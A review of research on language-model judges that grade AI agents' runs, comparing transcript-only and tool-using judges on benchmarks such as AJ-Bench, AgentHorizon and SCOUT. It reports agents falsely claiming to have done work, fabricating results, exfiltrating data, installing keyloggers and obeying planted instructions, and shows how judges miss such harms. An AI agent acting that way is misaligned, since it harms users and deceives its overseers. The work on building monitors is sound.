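Suppose the judge and every reviewer are each right about 85% of the requirements, and their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). The majority of three reviewers is right 94% of the time, because when one reviewer is wrong, the other two usually outvote them. The judge therefore agrees with the majority 81% of the time, although it is no more accurate than any single reviewer.

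A member of the panel would agree with the majority even more often, 87% of the time, because that person's own vote counts towards it. In DevAI, the experts reached a consensus by debate rather than by vote, but they presumably influenced the result in a similar way. The comparison with individual experts was therefore somewhat unfair to the judge, which did not contribute to the consensus.

In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of language-model agents, four experts and an automated judge labelled fabricated values in long transcripts. The experts did not see the judge's labels. The judge agreed with the experts' majority vote (Cohen's kappa of 0.71) more closely than the experts agreed with one another (0.40). The paper attributes this to the experts' different thresholds for calling something fabricated, which voting averaged out.

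A judge can also agree with individual experts more than the experts agree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts and model judges marked which claims an answer contained. Mean kappa was 0.59 between the better judge and an expert, but 0.48 between two experts. The judge may have been more consistent than the experts without having better standards. The researchers describe the result as alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it. They had also set in advance a minimum level of expert agreement for calling a judge adequate. Agreement fell below that minimum, so they did not say whether either judge was adequate. This seems right, since labels that experts disagree on this much are a poor standard for assessing a judge.

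Agreement between people isn't always lower than agreement between people and models. In the benchmark audit by Dong and colleagues, the two groups of people agreed with each other far more than with the models, although the sample was weighted towards cases on which the models had disagreed. The models in that audit could have improved a lot before human disagreement became the limit.

### Judges that run the software

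PRDBench comes closer to testing a judge that runs code. In *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 Python projects, each with a written specification and a list of test cases. The 1,262 test cases cover unit tests, interaction with a running program and comparison of output files. The judge runs on the open model Qwen3-Coder and can execute commands, supply simulated user input and send images to a second model. It has less freedom than the judges described earlier because the benchmark supplies the commands and the expected results.

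Fu and colleagues checked the judge against two people who scored 16 submissions from different coding agents, each for a different project. The judge gave the same score as the people on 230 of 282 test cases (81.6%). Most of the disagreements were large, with a gap of two points in 43 cases and one point in nine. Agreement was lowest on unit tests, at 79%, which is odd because the test program reports whether each test passed. Presumably the judge sometimes failed to set up or run the tests properly, or misreported the results.

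Agreement varied widely between projects, from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Fu and colleagues suggest that one early mistake can affect the judge's later verdicts on the same project, much as Zhuge and colleagues suspected of their memory component. The 282 cases are therefore far from independent. With only 16 projects and this much variation, the average could easily be 15 points too high or too low. The paper also doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed with each other, so readers can't tell how much of the 18% disagreement comes from the judge's errors.

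In *You Don't Know Until You Click*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a judge that opens finished applications and clicks, types and scrolls as a person would. Their framework, RealDevWorld, contains 194 requests for software such as games and data dashboards. The judge writes about 15 to 20 test cases for each application, then uses the application to mark each case as passed, failed or uncertain.

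The comparison with people used 49 of the applications, all built by one coding system. Three quality-assurance specialists carried out the judge's test cases by hand and scored each application against its original list of features. A senior expert made the final check. The judge's verdicts on test cases were 92% accurate, compared with 76% for the best of the other interactive systems. (The paper's conclusion gives an accuracy of "up to 87%" and doesn't explain the difference.) Across applications, the judge's feature scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85.

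The 92% accuracy shows that the judge carried out its own tests well, but not that they were the right tests, because the specialists checked the same cases. The feature scores are a better check on the choice of tests, although a correlation can be high even if one side is always more generous. On features, the judge and the specialists gave nearly the same average score (0.73 and 0.74). On test cases, the judge's average was 0.74 and the specialists' was 0.65. This nine-point gap is about as large as the judge's total error rate of 8%, so nearly all its mistakes must have been false acceptances. (The gap is slightly larger than the error rate, probably because the study averaged the two figures differently.) That is worrying for a judge that might approve software for release, and the accuracy figure doesn't show it.

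Bian and colleagues also compared the judge with one model that scored the source code and another that scored the appearance of screenshots. Their scores deviated from the human scores about three times as much as the judge's did. But the human scores measured whether the features worked, which a rating of appearance can't show, so these models were rather easy to outperform.

The results of the benchmark *WebDevJudge* (2025) were much less encouraging. It compares models' judgments of web applications with human preferences, using both static code and an agent that navigates the application, and concludes that current judges cannot effectively replace human evaluation. The researchers did not try to optimise their judging systems, so a better design might have done better. Predicting which website someone will prefer may also be harder than checking whether a button saves a form, because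 preference depends on many things that a test case leaves out.

Judges may also need more detailed instructions than people do. *Trace2Eval* scores coding agents' work from 0 to 2 on 11 dimensions, four of which require running or displaying the result. Two people score each piece of work, and a third reviews their reasons and the work before setting the reference score. The researchers refined the scoring guide until human reviewers agreed well, but when they gave the judge the same guide, its scores did not match the human ones closely enough. The judge reached human-level agreement on several dimensions after several rounds of more precise instructions about evidence and borderline cases. Since the researchers revised these instructions in response to disagreements with the reference scores, the best test would use work that played no part in the revision.

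### Judges that see only the recording

The main baseline for judges without access to the environment is *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,302 web agent runs from four models on five sets of tasks. Six experts on web agents labelled whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. The experts could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough, but the judges had only the recorded information.

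The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. It found 83.1% of the successes. The benchmarks' own scripts were more precise (83.8%) but found only 55.9% of the successes. When a second expert labelled one agent's runs on WebArena, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. This suggests that people can label these runs fairly consistently, but an agreement rate isn't directly comparable with a precision score. Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed, so the same judge could score higher or lower on a different mix of runs.

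Errors like these can change which agent appears to be better. On WebArena, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge reversed the order, with 50.0% and 52.6%, and so did the scripts, with 25.6% and 29.5%.

Some of the judges' mistakes came from missing evidence. One agent opened the wrong product but claimed in its reasoning to have opened the right one, and a judge without screenshots had little evidence to contradict that claim. Another agent, asked to buy a box of cereal, only added it to the cart, but the judge declared that the agent had bought it. Access to the shop's order database would have exposed this mistake, but so would a careful reading of the recording.

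Judges of recordings have improved since then. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, which selects the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and checks the agent's claims against them. They report that it passes between 1% and 8% of failed runs and agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. They tested it on different runs from those in AgentRewardBench and used a much newer model, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from its design. Still, the result suggests that the judges of 2025 were limited by more than a lack of environment access.

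The claim of human-level agreement calls for caution, because a judge can evidently match people on one collection of runs and do badly on another. Rosset and colleagues report that an earlier judge, WebVoyager, had agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70, which also matched human agreement. On their own runs, the same method wrongly passed at least 45% of the failures, although the agents, tasks and underlying models all differed. The Universal Verifier may face the same problem, because an expert refined it over 32 experiments by measuring its agreement with human labels, and kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7.

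### Rare violations

All these figures measure agreement on whether the agent completed the task. Agreement can be much lower on whether the agent also did something it shouldn't have. In AgentRewardBench, when a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged a run for harmful or unnecessary side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which looks for boundary violations by coding agents, found a similar contrast. Kappa between Gemini 3 Flash and the human annotators was 0.85 in a category called "File Read", but −0.01 for damage to the environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The researchers attribute the low scores mainly to the rarity of these violations. Kappa is defined as

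κ = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. When nearly every run is clean, P_e is close to 1, and a few disagreements are enough to wipe out the score.

For example, suppose people find violations in two of 100 runs, and the judge flags two other runs instead. They agree on 96% of the runs, but the agreement expected by chance is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. The judge deserves the low score because it missed both violations. But if it had flagged one of the right runs in place of a wrong one, kappa would have been 0.49. Two violations are too few to distinguish a useless judge from a fairly good one, no matter how many clean runs the sample includes.

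## Do tools make the verdict more accurate?

Tools usually help when they give the judge evidence that the transcript lacks. When they only let the judge search a recording, some models become more accurate and others become less accurate. In 2024, Zhuge and colleagues reported that a tool-using judge did far better than a transcript judge, but they tested it on one set of small coding tasks. Two benchmarks from 2026 are much broader. On AJ-Bench, tools raised the average score of both models tested on the full benchmark. On AgentHorizon, tools helped four of eight models and made the other four worse.

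### AJ-Bench: judges that can open the environment

AJ-Bench contains 155 tasks and 516 runs, which Shi and colleagues drew from existing benchmarks. In the search tasks, a system such as Gemini Deep Research uses the web to answer a question. "Deep" questions need several linked steps, such as finding three films that opened on the same day in China and the United States. "Wide" questions require a table of many facts. In the file and database tasks, an agent reorganises folders or changes records. In the office tasks, it edits a presentation, document or spreadsheet by clicking and typing.

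The transcript judge gets the task and the trajectory. The tool-using judge also gets a web browser for the search tasks. For the other tasks, it gets a working copy of the environment, rebuilt by replaying the agent's actions.

The reference labels vary in quality. For the file and database tasks, the labels come from the original benchmark's scripts, which Shi and colleagues checked by hand. For the office tasks, they inspected every run themselves because they did not trust the scripts to catch every case. Human annotators labelled the deep searches. But the labels for the wide searches are majority votes of six language models, so a high score there may only mean that the judge agrees with other models.

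The table gives F1 for each set of tasks. GPT-5-mini ran at its low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning.

| F1 (number of runs) | Always "pass" | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek, no tools | DeepSeek, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search (27) | 64 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep search (156) | 80 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files (129) | 62 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
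| Databases (100) | 64 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations (42) | 67 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Documents (24) | 67 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets (38) | 67 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Mean of the seven sets | 67 | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Every entry improved with tools, and each model gained 13 points on average. The smallest gain, 1.8 points for GPT-5-mini on databases, is well within the variation between repeated runs.

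#### Comparison with a judge that passes everything

The "always pass" column depends on how many runs succeeded. Shi and colleagues don't give that share directly, but it follows from their error rates. If P is the judge's precision, R its recall and F its false acceptance rate, the share of successes is

p = PF ÷ (PF + R(1 − P))

For files, this gives a success rate of about 45%, or 58 of the 129 runs. The same method gives success rates of 47 in 100 for the database runs, half for the office runs, and roughly 66% for the deep-search items and 47% for the wide-search items. A judge that passed everything would then have an average F1 of about 67.

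Without tools, both models in the table score below that baseline, as do seven of the other eleven models that Shi and colleagues tested this way, including GPT-5 (61.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (66.8). Even with tools, GPT-5-mini is still below the baseline on deep search, and DeepSeek is only slightly above it.

A judge can score below "always pass" and still do better than chance, because F1 for successes heavily penalizes strict judges. On presentations, GPT-5-mini without tools rejected two thirds of the good runs but passed only 14% of the bad ones. Its F1 was 22 points below the baseline, but its balanced accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

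A judge that sees no evidence of a fault can also get a respectable score. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories, although none of these faults had changed the reply. It flagged the correct runs equally often, since its input was identical. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on correct runs from the flag rate on faulty ones, so that a judge that cannot distinguish them scores 0. This difference equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 100%.

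The gains from tools on AJ-Bench remain when measured by balanced accuracy. GPT-5-mini's mean across the seven sets, calculated from the error rates, rises from 60.7% to 72.6% with tools, and DeepSeek's rises from 64.6% to 75.1%.

#### Which errors the tools removed

With tools, DeepSeek mostly became better at recognising good work. On files, its false rejection rate fell from 30% to 9%, but its false acceptance rate stayed at about 50%, even though it could open the folder that the agent left behind. On databases, its false acceptance rate fell from 70% to 57%.

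On deep search, DeepSeek accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect items, so its false rejections fell from 49% to 17% while its false acceptances rose from 21% to 36%. Its balanced accuracy rose by eight points and its F1 by 19. F1 rose more because a lenient judge scores well on it when most items are correct.

The office tasks account for 77% of GPT-5-mini's overall improvement. They make up a fifth of the runs but three of the seven sets in the average. On the other four sets, its F1 rose by only five points on average.

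The transcript judge was at a serious disadvantage on the office tasks. In one published example, an agent has to move a picture to the right side of a slide. The trajectory lists only mouse coordinates and the names of screenshot files. A model reading this text can tell that the agent dragged something from left to right, but not that the picture moved. The tool-using judge found the picture's new position in the accessibility tree, and it could also open the recorded screen from any step of the run. Some of the improvement on office tasks may therefore come from seeing the recording properly, which a judge could do without access to the live application.

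The instructions to the two judges also differed. For office tasks, Shi and colleagues told the tool-using judge to assess the result rather than the method, and to look through every relevant sheet or slide before failing a run. They gave the transcript judge much briefer guidance. On search tasks, both judges had to mark any claim they couldn't verify as wrong. A judge that cannot open the cited pages must rely on its memory, so this rule tends to make it reject true claims about obscure subjects.

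#### Can a better model replace the tools?

Shi and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best transcript judges. Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools and only about two points below DeepSeek with tools. Gemini was slightly ahead of DeepSeek on wide search, files and databases. DeepSeek's advantage came almost entirely from the office tasks, where the trajectory's text is least informative.

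The evidence is much better for a narrower claim, that a given model judges more accurately with tools than without them. Shi and colleagues tested four more models on wide search, files and presentations, and tools raised F1 in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On presentations, the gain ranged from three points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 40 points for GLM-4.7, whose score without tools was very low. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on files, where F1 fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

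### Turns, reasoning, screenshots and harness

A judge needs enough turns to find the evidence. When Shi and colleagues raised DeepSeek's turn limit, its F1 improved on every set they tried, and the first few extra turns helped most. F1 rose more on documents and presentations than on the other sets, perhaps because the judge has to move through an application one click at a time.

More reasoning had less effect. GPT-5-mini averaged 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without extended reasoning and 77.1 with it, a smaller difference than the variation of more than a point between its runs. GPT-5-mini's apparent decline at high effort is also weak evidence that more reasoning hurts. Its largest drop, from 72.0 to 63.6, was on documents, which had only 24 runs. If each score comes from a single pass, the judge made seven errors on those runs at medium effort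 and eight at high.

Shi and colleagues also compared screenshots with accessibility trees. Screenshots alone worked best for documents, and using both worked best for spreadsheets. For presentations, the tree alone did about as well as both together. They suggest that redundant input can distract the judge. Each set had only 24 to 42 runs, so the rankings could easily change.

The harness can make a bigger difference, and an unsuitable one can leave a judge less accurate than it would be without tools. Most of the AJ-Bench results use a harness that lets the model decide when to call a tool. Shi and colleagues also tried ReAct, which makes the model write out its reasoning and an action at every step. On presentations, ReAct raised DeepSeek's F1 from 83.1 to 95.2 but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 76.3 to 64.9. On wide search, GPT-5-mini scored 51.1 with ReAct, about ten points lower than it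 scored without tools.

### AgentHorizon: judges that can only search a recording

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on long recordings of desktop work. Several of the researchers had also worked on AgentRewardBench, but this time people performed the tasks, and the researchers created the failures by swapping instructions.

An annotator writes two instructions that differ in some requirement and records a correct run for each. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other. In one failure, the user asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it as requested. The judge has to notice the wrong shape to detect the failure, because every step looks competent.

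The annotators produced 425 pairs of instructions. After review, Lù and colleagues kept 523 successes and all 850 failures, for a total of 1,373 judging items. The median recording has 121 steps, and most tasks use two desktop applications. There is no measure of how often independent reviewers agreed on the labels.

The deciding evidence is usually somewhere in the middle of the recording. A judge given the instruction and only the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, about the same as guessing. With the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, it reached 57.7%. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B passed 98.9% of the recordings, matched and swapped alike.

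The direct judge, which this report calls a transcript judge, gets the whole recording in one request, with every screenshot reduced to 512 × 332 pixels. For some models, Lù and colleagues also combined four screenshots into one image to save space. The tool-using judge works in a coding harness such as Codex or OpenCode, where it finds the recording on disk and chooses which screenshots to open. Neither judge can inspect the applications or the files that the person produced.

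The table covers the eight models tested both with and without tools on the 528 items of the hard split. Each cell gives the result without tools first.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on successes | Accuracy on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 → 80.9% | 56.4 → 71.8% | 80.7 → 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 → 77.7% | 70.0 → 65.6% | 84.7 → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 → 69.2% | 85.9 → 67.4% | 47.2 → 71.1% |
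| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 → 70.4% | 93.8 → 75.3% | 61.5 → 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5 → 64.6% | 95.2 → 77.1% | 43.9 → 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6 → 52.1% | 64.8 → 58.6% | 42.5 → 45.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5 → 49.4% | 44.5 → 70.5% | 48.5 → 28.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 → 46.8% | 63.0 → 61.7% | 57.1 → 31.9% |

GPT-5.5 gained 12 points, Qwen 3.6 27B lost seven, and Gemma 4 31B lost 13. With this few items, differences of two or three points don't mean much, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, did about equally well either way.

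For five of the eight models, tools mainly made the judge stricter, so it caught more failures but rejected more good runs. Qwen 3.6 27B gained 4 points of accuracy on failures and lost 18 on successes. GPT-5.4 mini also lost 18 points on successes but gained 24 on failures, so its balanced accuracy rose slightly. Only GPT-5.5 improved on both. In AJ-Bench, by contrast, tools cut DeepSeek's false rejections on files and left its false acceptances unchanged.

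One possible explanation is that the models looked at too little of the recording. GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 screenshots per run and Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30, while Qwen 3.6 27B opened six and the two Gemma models opened about one each, the minimum set in the instructions. When Qwen judged directly, it saw every step, although in small images. A judge that opens six of 121 screenshots may miss the step that satisfies a requirement and then fail the run. But the number of screenshots can't fully explain the results, because Claude Opus 4.7 opened only eight and reached 76.0%.

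#### How the hard split was chosen

The way the hard items were selected partly favours direct judges. Lù and colleagues had three open models, one of them an earlier Qwen, judge each item eight times using tools. They put an item in the hard split if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were correct. The hard split therefore consists of items that tool-using open models often misjudge, and a model with similar weaknesses will look worse there.

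The easier split should have the opposite bias, since it contains the items that those models usually got right. Qwen 3.6 27B still did worse with tools there, scoring 93.6% with them and 96.0% without. So the selection may exaggerate Qwen's loss on the hard split, but it probably isn't the only cause. GPT-5.5 did better with tools on both splits, rising from 84.4% to 92.6% on the easier one.

#### The same model in a different harness

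GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% on the hard split as a direct judge, 77.2% in OpenCode and 80.9% in Codex, so its improvement does not depend on one harness. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands, a range of 20 points with the same prompt and recordings. All three results were below its score without tools.

Lù and colleagues recommend using the harness made for the model, if one exists, or trying several. Their results give some support to the first option for GPT-5.5. But Qwen also did best in OpenAI's Codex, slightly ahead of OpenCode and far ahead of OpenHands, so trying several is safer.

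#### Unwanted side effects

In 232 of the failures with a labelled cause, the person followed the instruction but also did something harmful or costly that was not part of it. One of these recordings shows a project update followed by a post to a company-wide Slack channel. Claude Opus 4.7 judged it a success, while GPT-5.5 judged it a failure.

Judges rarely identified these cases. GPT-5.5 did best, with 24%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 12%, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 7% and Qwen 3.6 27B with 6%. The Gemma models identified none. A case counted as identified only if the judge failed the run and named a side effect as the reason, so these figures understate how often judges failed the runs. On the hard split, GPT-5.5 wrongly passed about 30 failures of all kinds. Even if all of them were side effects, it failed at least about 77 of the 107 side-effect items, so it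 usually noticed that something was wrong but misclassified it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly passed 74 failures, so by the same calculation it may have failed as few as 33 of the 107.

A wrong category matters a lot if the developer wants to know whether an agent is dangerous or merely careless about details, though it may not matter if they only need a pass or a fail.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

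The most important difference is probably what information the tools give the judge. On AJ-Bench, the judge can obtain facts that the transcript doesn't contain, such as the current contents of a folder. On AgentHorizon, the direct judge already has every screenshot, and tools only let the judge choose among them and see them more sharply. VeriCUA's results fit this pattern. It clearly outperformed simpler judges when it could inspect the machine, but did no better than a good single-request judge on the full set of human-labelled recordings.

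The failures also differ. AJ-Bench contains mistakes that agents actually made, and one check can expose many of them, such as a missing file or a wrong value. The AgentHorizon failures are skilled work done for a slightly different request. Nothing is broken, so the judge has to compare many details with the instruction, and opening more screenshots helps only if it knows which detail to look for. AgentHorizon has none of the loops, crashes and abandoned tasks that are common in agents' runs, so its results may understate how well judges detect ordinary failures.

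Both benchmarks also change more than the judge's tools. On AJ-Bench, the instructions differ. On AgentHorizon, the image size, the handling of long inputs and the harness all change, and Lù and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate these effects. A cleaner experiment would keep the runs, the model and the harness fixed, and vary only whether the judge can open the live environment. VeriCUA's ablation on phone tasks came closer, since it removed only the code tools.

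The choice of judge model matters too. GPT-5.5 gained from tools even on recordings, so a strong enough model can evidently search effectively when free to do so. Nobody ran GPT-5.5 on AJ-Bench or DeepSeek-V3.2 on AgentHorizon in these studies, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of judges.

### SCOUT: checking for harm as well as completion

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a third comparison in *SCOUT*, between judges with access to the live machine and judges with only screenshots. For each desktop run, they asked whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything unsafe.

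SCOUT works in two stages. In the first, a model without tools writes one list of things to check for completion and another for safety. To write the safety list, it reads the actions of the agent being judged but not that agent's reasoning, which Chen and colleagues remove because the agent may make false claims about its own work. In the second stage, a probing agent checks the listed points on the machine, in the state the judged agent left it. The probing agent has up to 20 turns, in which it can run shell commands and Python, operate the graphical interface, and retrieve recorded screenshots.

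The completion judge's instructions include the rule that "Absence of proof that the agent acted is NOT proof of failure". A run succeeds if the final state meets the requirement, even if the judge never saw the step that achieved it. The instructions also warn against failing a run because a search was done in the wrong place. This addresses the kind of false rejection that was common on AgentHorizon. But the judge is also instructed to be extremely strict before declaring success, and Chen and colleagues did not test the rule separately, so its effect is unknown.

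The evaluation compared SCOUT with three transcript judges and two tool-using judges, IRA and VAGEN, which were designed to check task completion. All of them received the same general definition of unsafe behaviour. The results below are for AutoElicit-Bench, a set of ordinary requests that can lead an agent to cause harm, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge model.

| Judge | Evidence | Completion F1 | Unsafe F1 |
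|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 43.5 | 11.1 |
| DistRL | Final screenshot | 40.0 | 17.6 |
| ZeroGUI | All screenshots and actions | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| IRA | Live environment | 68.6 | 38.9 |
| VAGEN | Live environment | 68.7 | 29.4 |
| SCOUT | Live environment, after writing checklists | 74.5 | 75.4 |

All three judges with access to the live machine scored higher on completion than the three without it, as on AJ-Bench. The scores are less impressive next to those of a judge that passes every run. In a related experiment with the same agent, between 43% and 50% of runs completed the task. At those rates, such a judge would earn an F1 of 60 to 67, higher than any transcript judge and only slightly lower than IRA and VAGEN. SCOUT led on completion with this agent, but when Kimi K2.5 performed the tasks, VAGEN scored 79.7 and SCOUT 76.7.

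On safety, IRA and VAGEN did far worse than ZeroGUI, which had no tools. If about 30% of the runs were unsafe, as in the related experiment, a judge that called every run unsafe would have an F1 of 46, higher than either of theirs. IRA and VAGEN could inspect the whole machine but didn't look for the right things. In one example, an agent asked to convert a receipt to PDF uploaded it to an outside website. A plain tool-using judge missed the risk to the user's privacy. SCOUT had put the upload on its safety list before it began to investigate, and it judged the run unsafe.

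In another run, the tools did reveal harm that no screenshot showed. The user asked the agent to change the permissions of all files in a folder and "any related parent directories", and the agent applied the change to the entire home directory. SCOUT listed the affected files and found that password databases had become readable by every user of the machine. The request was loosely worded, so the verdict also depended on a judgment about what the user could reasonably have wanted.

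#### Tools can crowd out reasoning

SCOUT scored much higher with a separate first stage than without one. When Chen and colleagues had the judge write its safety list and investigate within a single prompt, unsafe F1 fell from 75.4 to 53.1 with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, from 69.2 to 40.9 with Kimi K2.5, and from 54.5 to 12.5 with Qwen3.5-9B.

They also counted the tokens that each model spent on reasoning while it wrote the list.

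| Reasoning tokens per task | GPT-5.6 Terra | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools available | 1,642 | 6,847 | 9,872 |
| One dummy tool available | 1,099 | 5,916 | 5,910 |
| Same prompt as the investigation | 204 | 252 | 269 |

Even a tool that did nothing useful reduced how much the models reasoned. Chen and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use tools instead of reasoning because this works on many tasks. That could also explain some of the losses on AgentHorizon, where a model that opens files immediately may never identify the detail that separates the two instructions. Nobody has tested this explanation on AgentHorizon, but it would be easy to try a judge that first lists the requirements without using tools.

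The comparison is imperfect because each tool-using judge needed a live machine and so assessed a fresh set of runs, while the transcript judges shared one fixed set. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect easier or harder runs. Chen and colleagues also built their own versions of missing parts of VAGEN and adapted it to a job it was not designed for.

On a second benchmark, OS-Blind, SCOUT's safety verdicts were correct 76.4% of the time, compared with 70.0% for ZeroGUI and 39% to 53% for the plain tool-using judges. OS-Blind's tasks are built around harmful outcomes, and the two judges that saw only the final screenshot were right about a quarter of the time. Most of the runs were probably unsafe. If so, a judge that always answered "unsafe" might do about as well as SCOUT.

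Chen and colleagues also ran a small test on 100 coding tasks, with Qwen3.6-35B as the judge model. On runs by Claude Opus 4.6, SCOUT's unsafe F1 was 43.1, compared with 4.3 for a judge without tools. On runs by Qwen3.5-9B, the scores were 63.2 and 34.5. Commands such as `make` can run operations defined in other files, so a transcript may not show what a coding agent did to the machine.

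## Should the judge see the agent's record, the final state, or both?

Detecting harm requires both the agent's record and the final state, because each contains evidence that the other lacks. It is less clear whether one judge should see both or two judges should see one each. There is less evidence about judging task success, and it supports a somewhat different conclusion.

The main argument for inspecting the final state is that the agent's claims can't change it. `customers.csv` contains 60 duplicates no matter what the agent says in its closing message. The trajectory is less independent of the agent, which writes part of it. Even if a developer removes the agent's messages and reasoning, the agent still chose which commands to run, and therefore which results appear in the trajectory.

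A judge that sees only the final state can miss misconduct that leaves it unchanged, such as reading a forbidden salary file. The trajectory can also expose fabricated results. If a user asks how fast a program runs, an agent could put a plausible number in its report without running the program, and the report would look the same as if the agent had measured the speed. Harm that an agent nearly caused matters too. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of how agents behave when their tasks are impossible, argues that evaluators need the trajectory to tell robust compliance from runs that "merely happen to terminate safely".

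A judge can also use only part of the trajectory. *EVIDENT* (2026) describes a judge that reads the screenshots but disregards the agent's thoughts unless the screen shows the same information. SCOUT similarly writes its safety checklist from the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

### Three judges with different evidence

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared three judges on the same runs:

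- The trajectory judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its final message in a single request.
- The state judge inspects the environment with read-only tools and never sees the agent's actions or messages.
- The combined judge has the state judge's tools and the trajectory.

On each set of tasks, all three judges used the same DeepSeek model and the same definition of harm. But the trajectory judge had no tools, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence. That judge might have found more if it could have searched the record over many turns.

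The runs came from three sets. In the file tasks, an agent with a shell copies private logs or installs a keylogger, for example. In the browser tasks, an agent steals payment details or tampers with the user's saved data. The third set, OS-Harm, contains recordings of desktop agents that helped with a harmful request, obeyed instructions planted in a document, or caused damage by mistake.

The table covers the 127 confirmed harms. The union reports harm if either the trajectory judge or the state judge does.

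| | File tasks | Browser tasks | OS-Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harms | 44 | 22 | 61 | 127 |
| Found by both judges | 28 | 5 | 33 | 66 |
| Found only by the state judge | 11 | 16 | 6 | 33 |
| Found only by the trajectory judge | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Found by neither | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| Recall, trajectory judge | 68% | 23% | 67% | 60% |
| Recall, state judge | 89% | 95% | 64% | 78% |
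| Recall, union | 93% | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| Recall, combined judge | 91% | 91% | 69% | 80% |

Many of the harms that only the state judge found looked routine in the trajectory. In one browser task, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory showed the agent saving a card but not that the user's card was gone. The trajectory judge did especially badly on browser tasks, probably because it is usually harder to tell from the record what a click did than what a shell command did.

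The state judge also detected more harms than the benchmark's own scripts when the agent took an unexpected route. In eight file tasks, Setia and colleagues changed only the folder that the stolen data went to. The scripts detected none of these harms, the trajectory judge detected four, and the state judge detected all eight.

Of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge found, eight were from OS-Harm runs in which the harm was that the agent followed an instruction, without changing the environment. One of the other two, involving malicious entries in a network settings file, is doubtful because the evidence suggests that the entries were there before the agent started.

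Both judges missed some harms. In one file task, a keylogger had not yet produced its effect when the state judge looked. In another, the agent had deleted some documents, and the state judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The combined judge recognised both harms.

#### Why the order reverses on OS-Harm

The state judge found far more harms than the trajectory judge on the file and browser tasks, but slightly fewer on OS-Harm. The labels may explain part of this reversal. For the file and browser tasks, a program confirmed each harm by inspecting the environment, so every harm had left evidence there. OS-Harm's human annotators worked from the trajectory. In each set, the judge that did better was the one that saw evidence closer to what the labels were based on. Overall recall (78% for the state judge and 60% for the trajectory judge) therefore depends on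 the mix of tasks, and doesn't show that the state is generally the better source.

"State" also means something different on OS-Harm. The benchmark provides recordings instead of a live machine, so the state judge read the recorded screens and the files as they were before the run. It could see what had changed on screen but could not open files the agent had saved.

#### False alarms

OS-Harm provides the best measure of false alarms, meaning harmless runs that a judge reports as harmful. On its 86 harmless runs, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms (7%), the state judge 14 (16%) and the union 15 (17%). The union found six more harms than the trajectory judge alone but raised nine more false alarms, so its balanced accuracy was no better (about 80% for both). On these runs, adding the state judge is worthwhile only if missing a harm is worse than investigating a false alarm.

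The state judge raised no false alarms on the 53 harmless browser runs, but it gave no verdict on 26 of them. In 18 of those 26, it repeated the same check until the software stopped it. A judge can report harm as soon as it finds one suspicious file, but if it finds nothing, it has to decide when it has checked enough.

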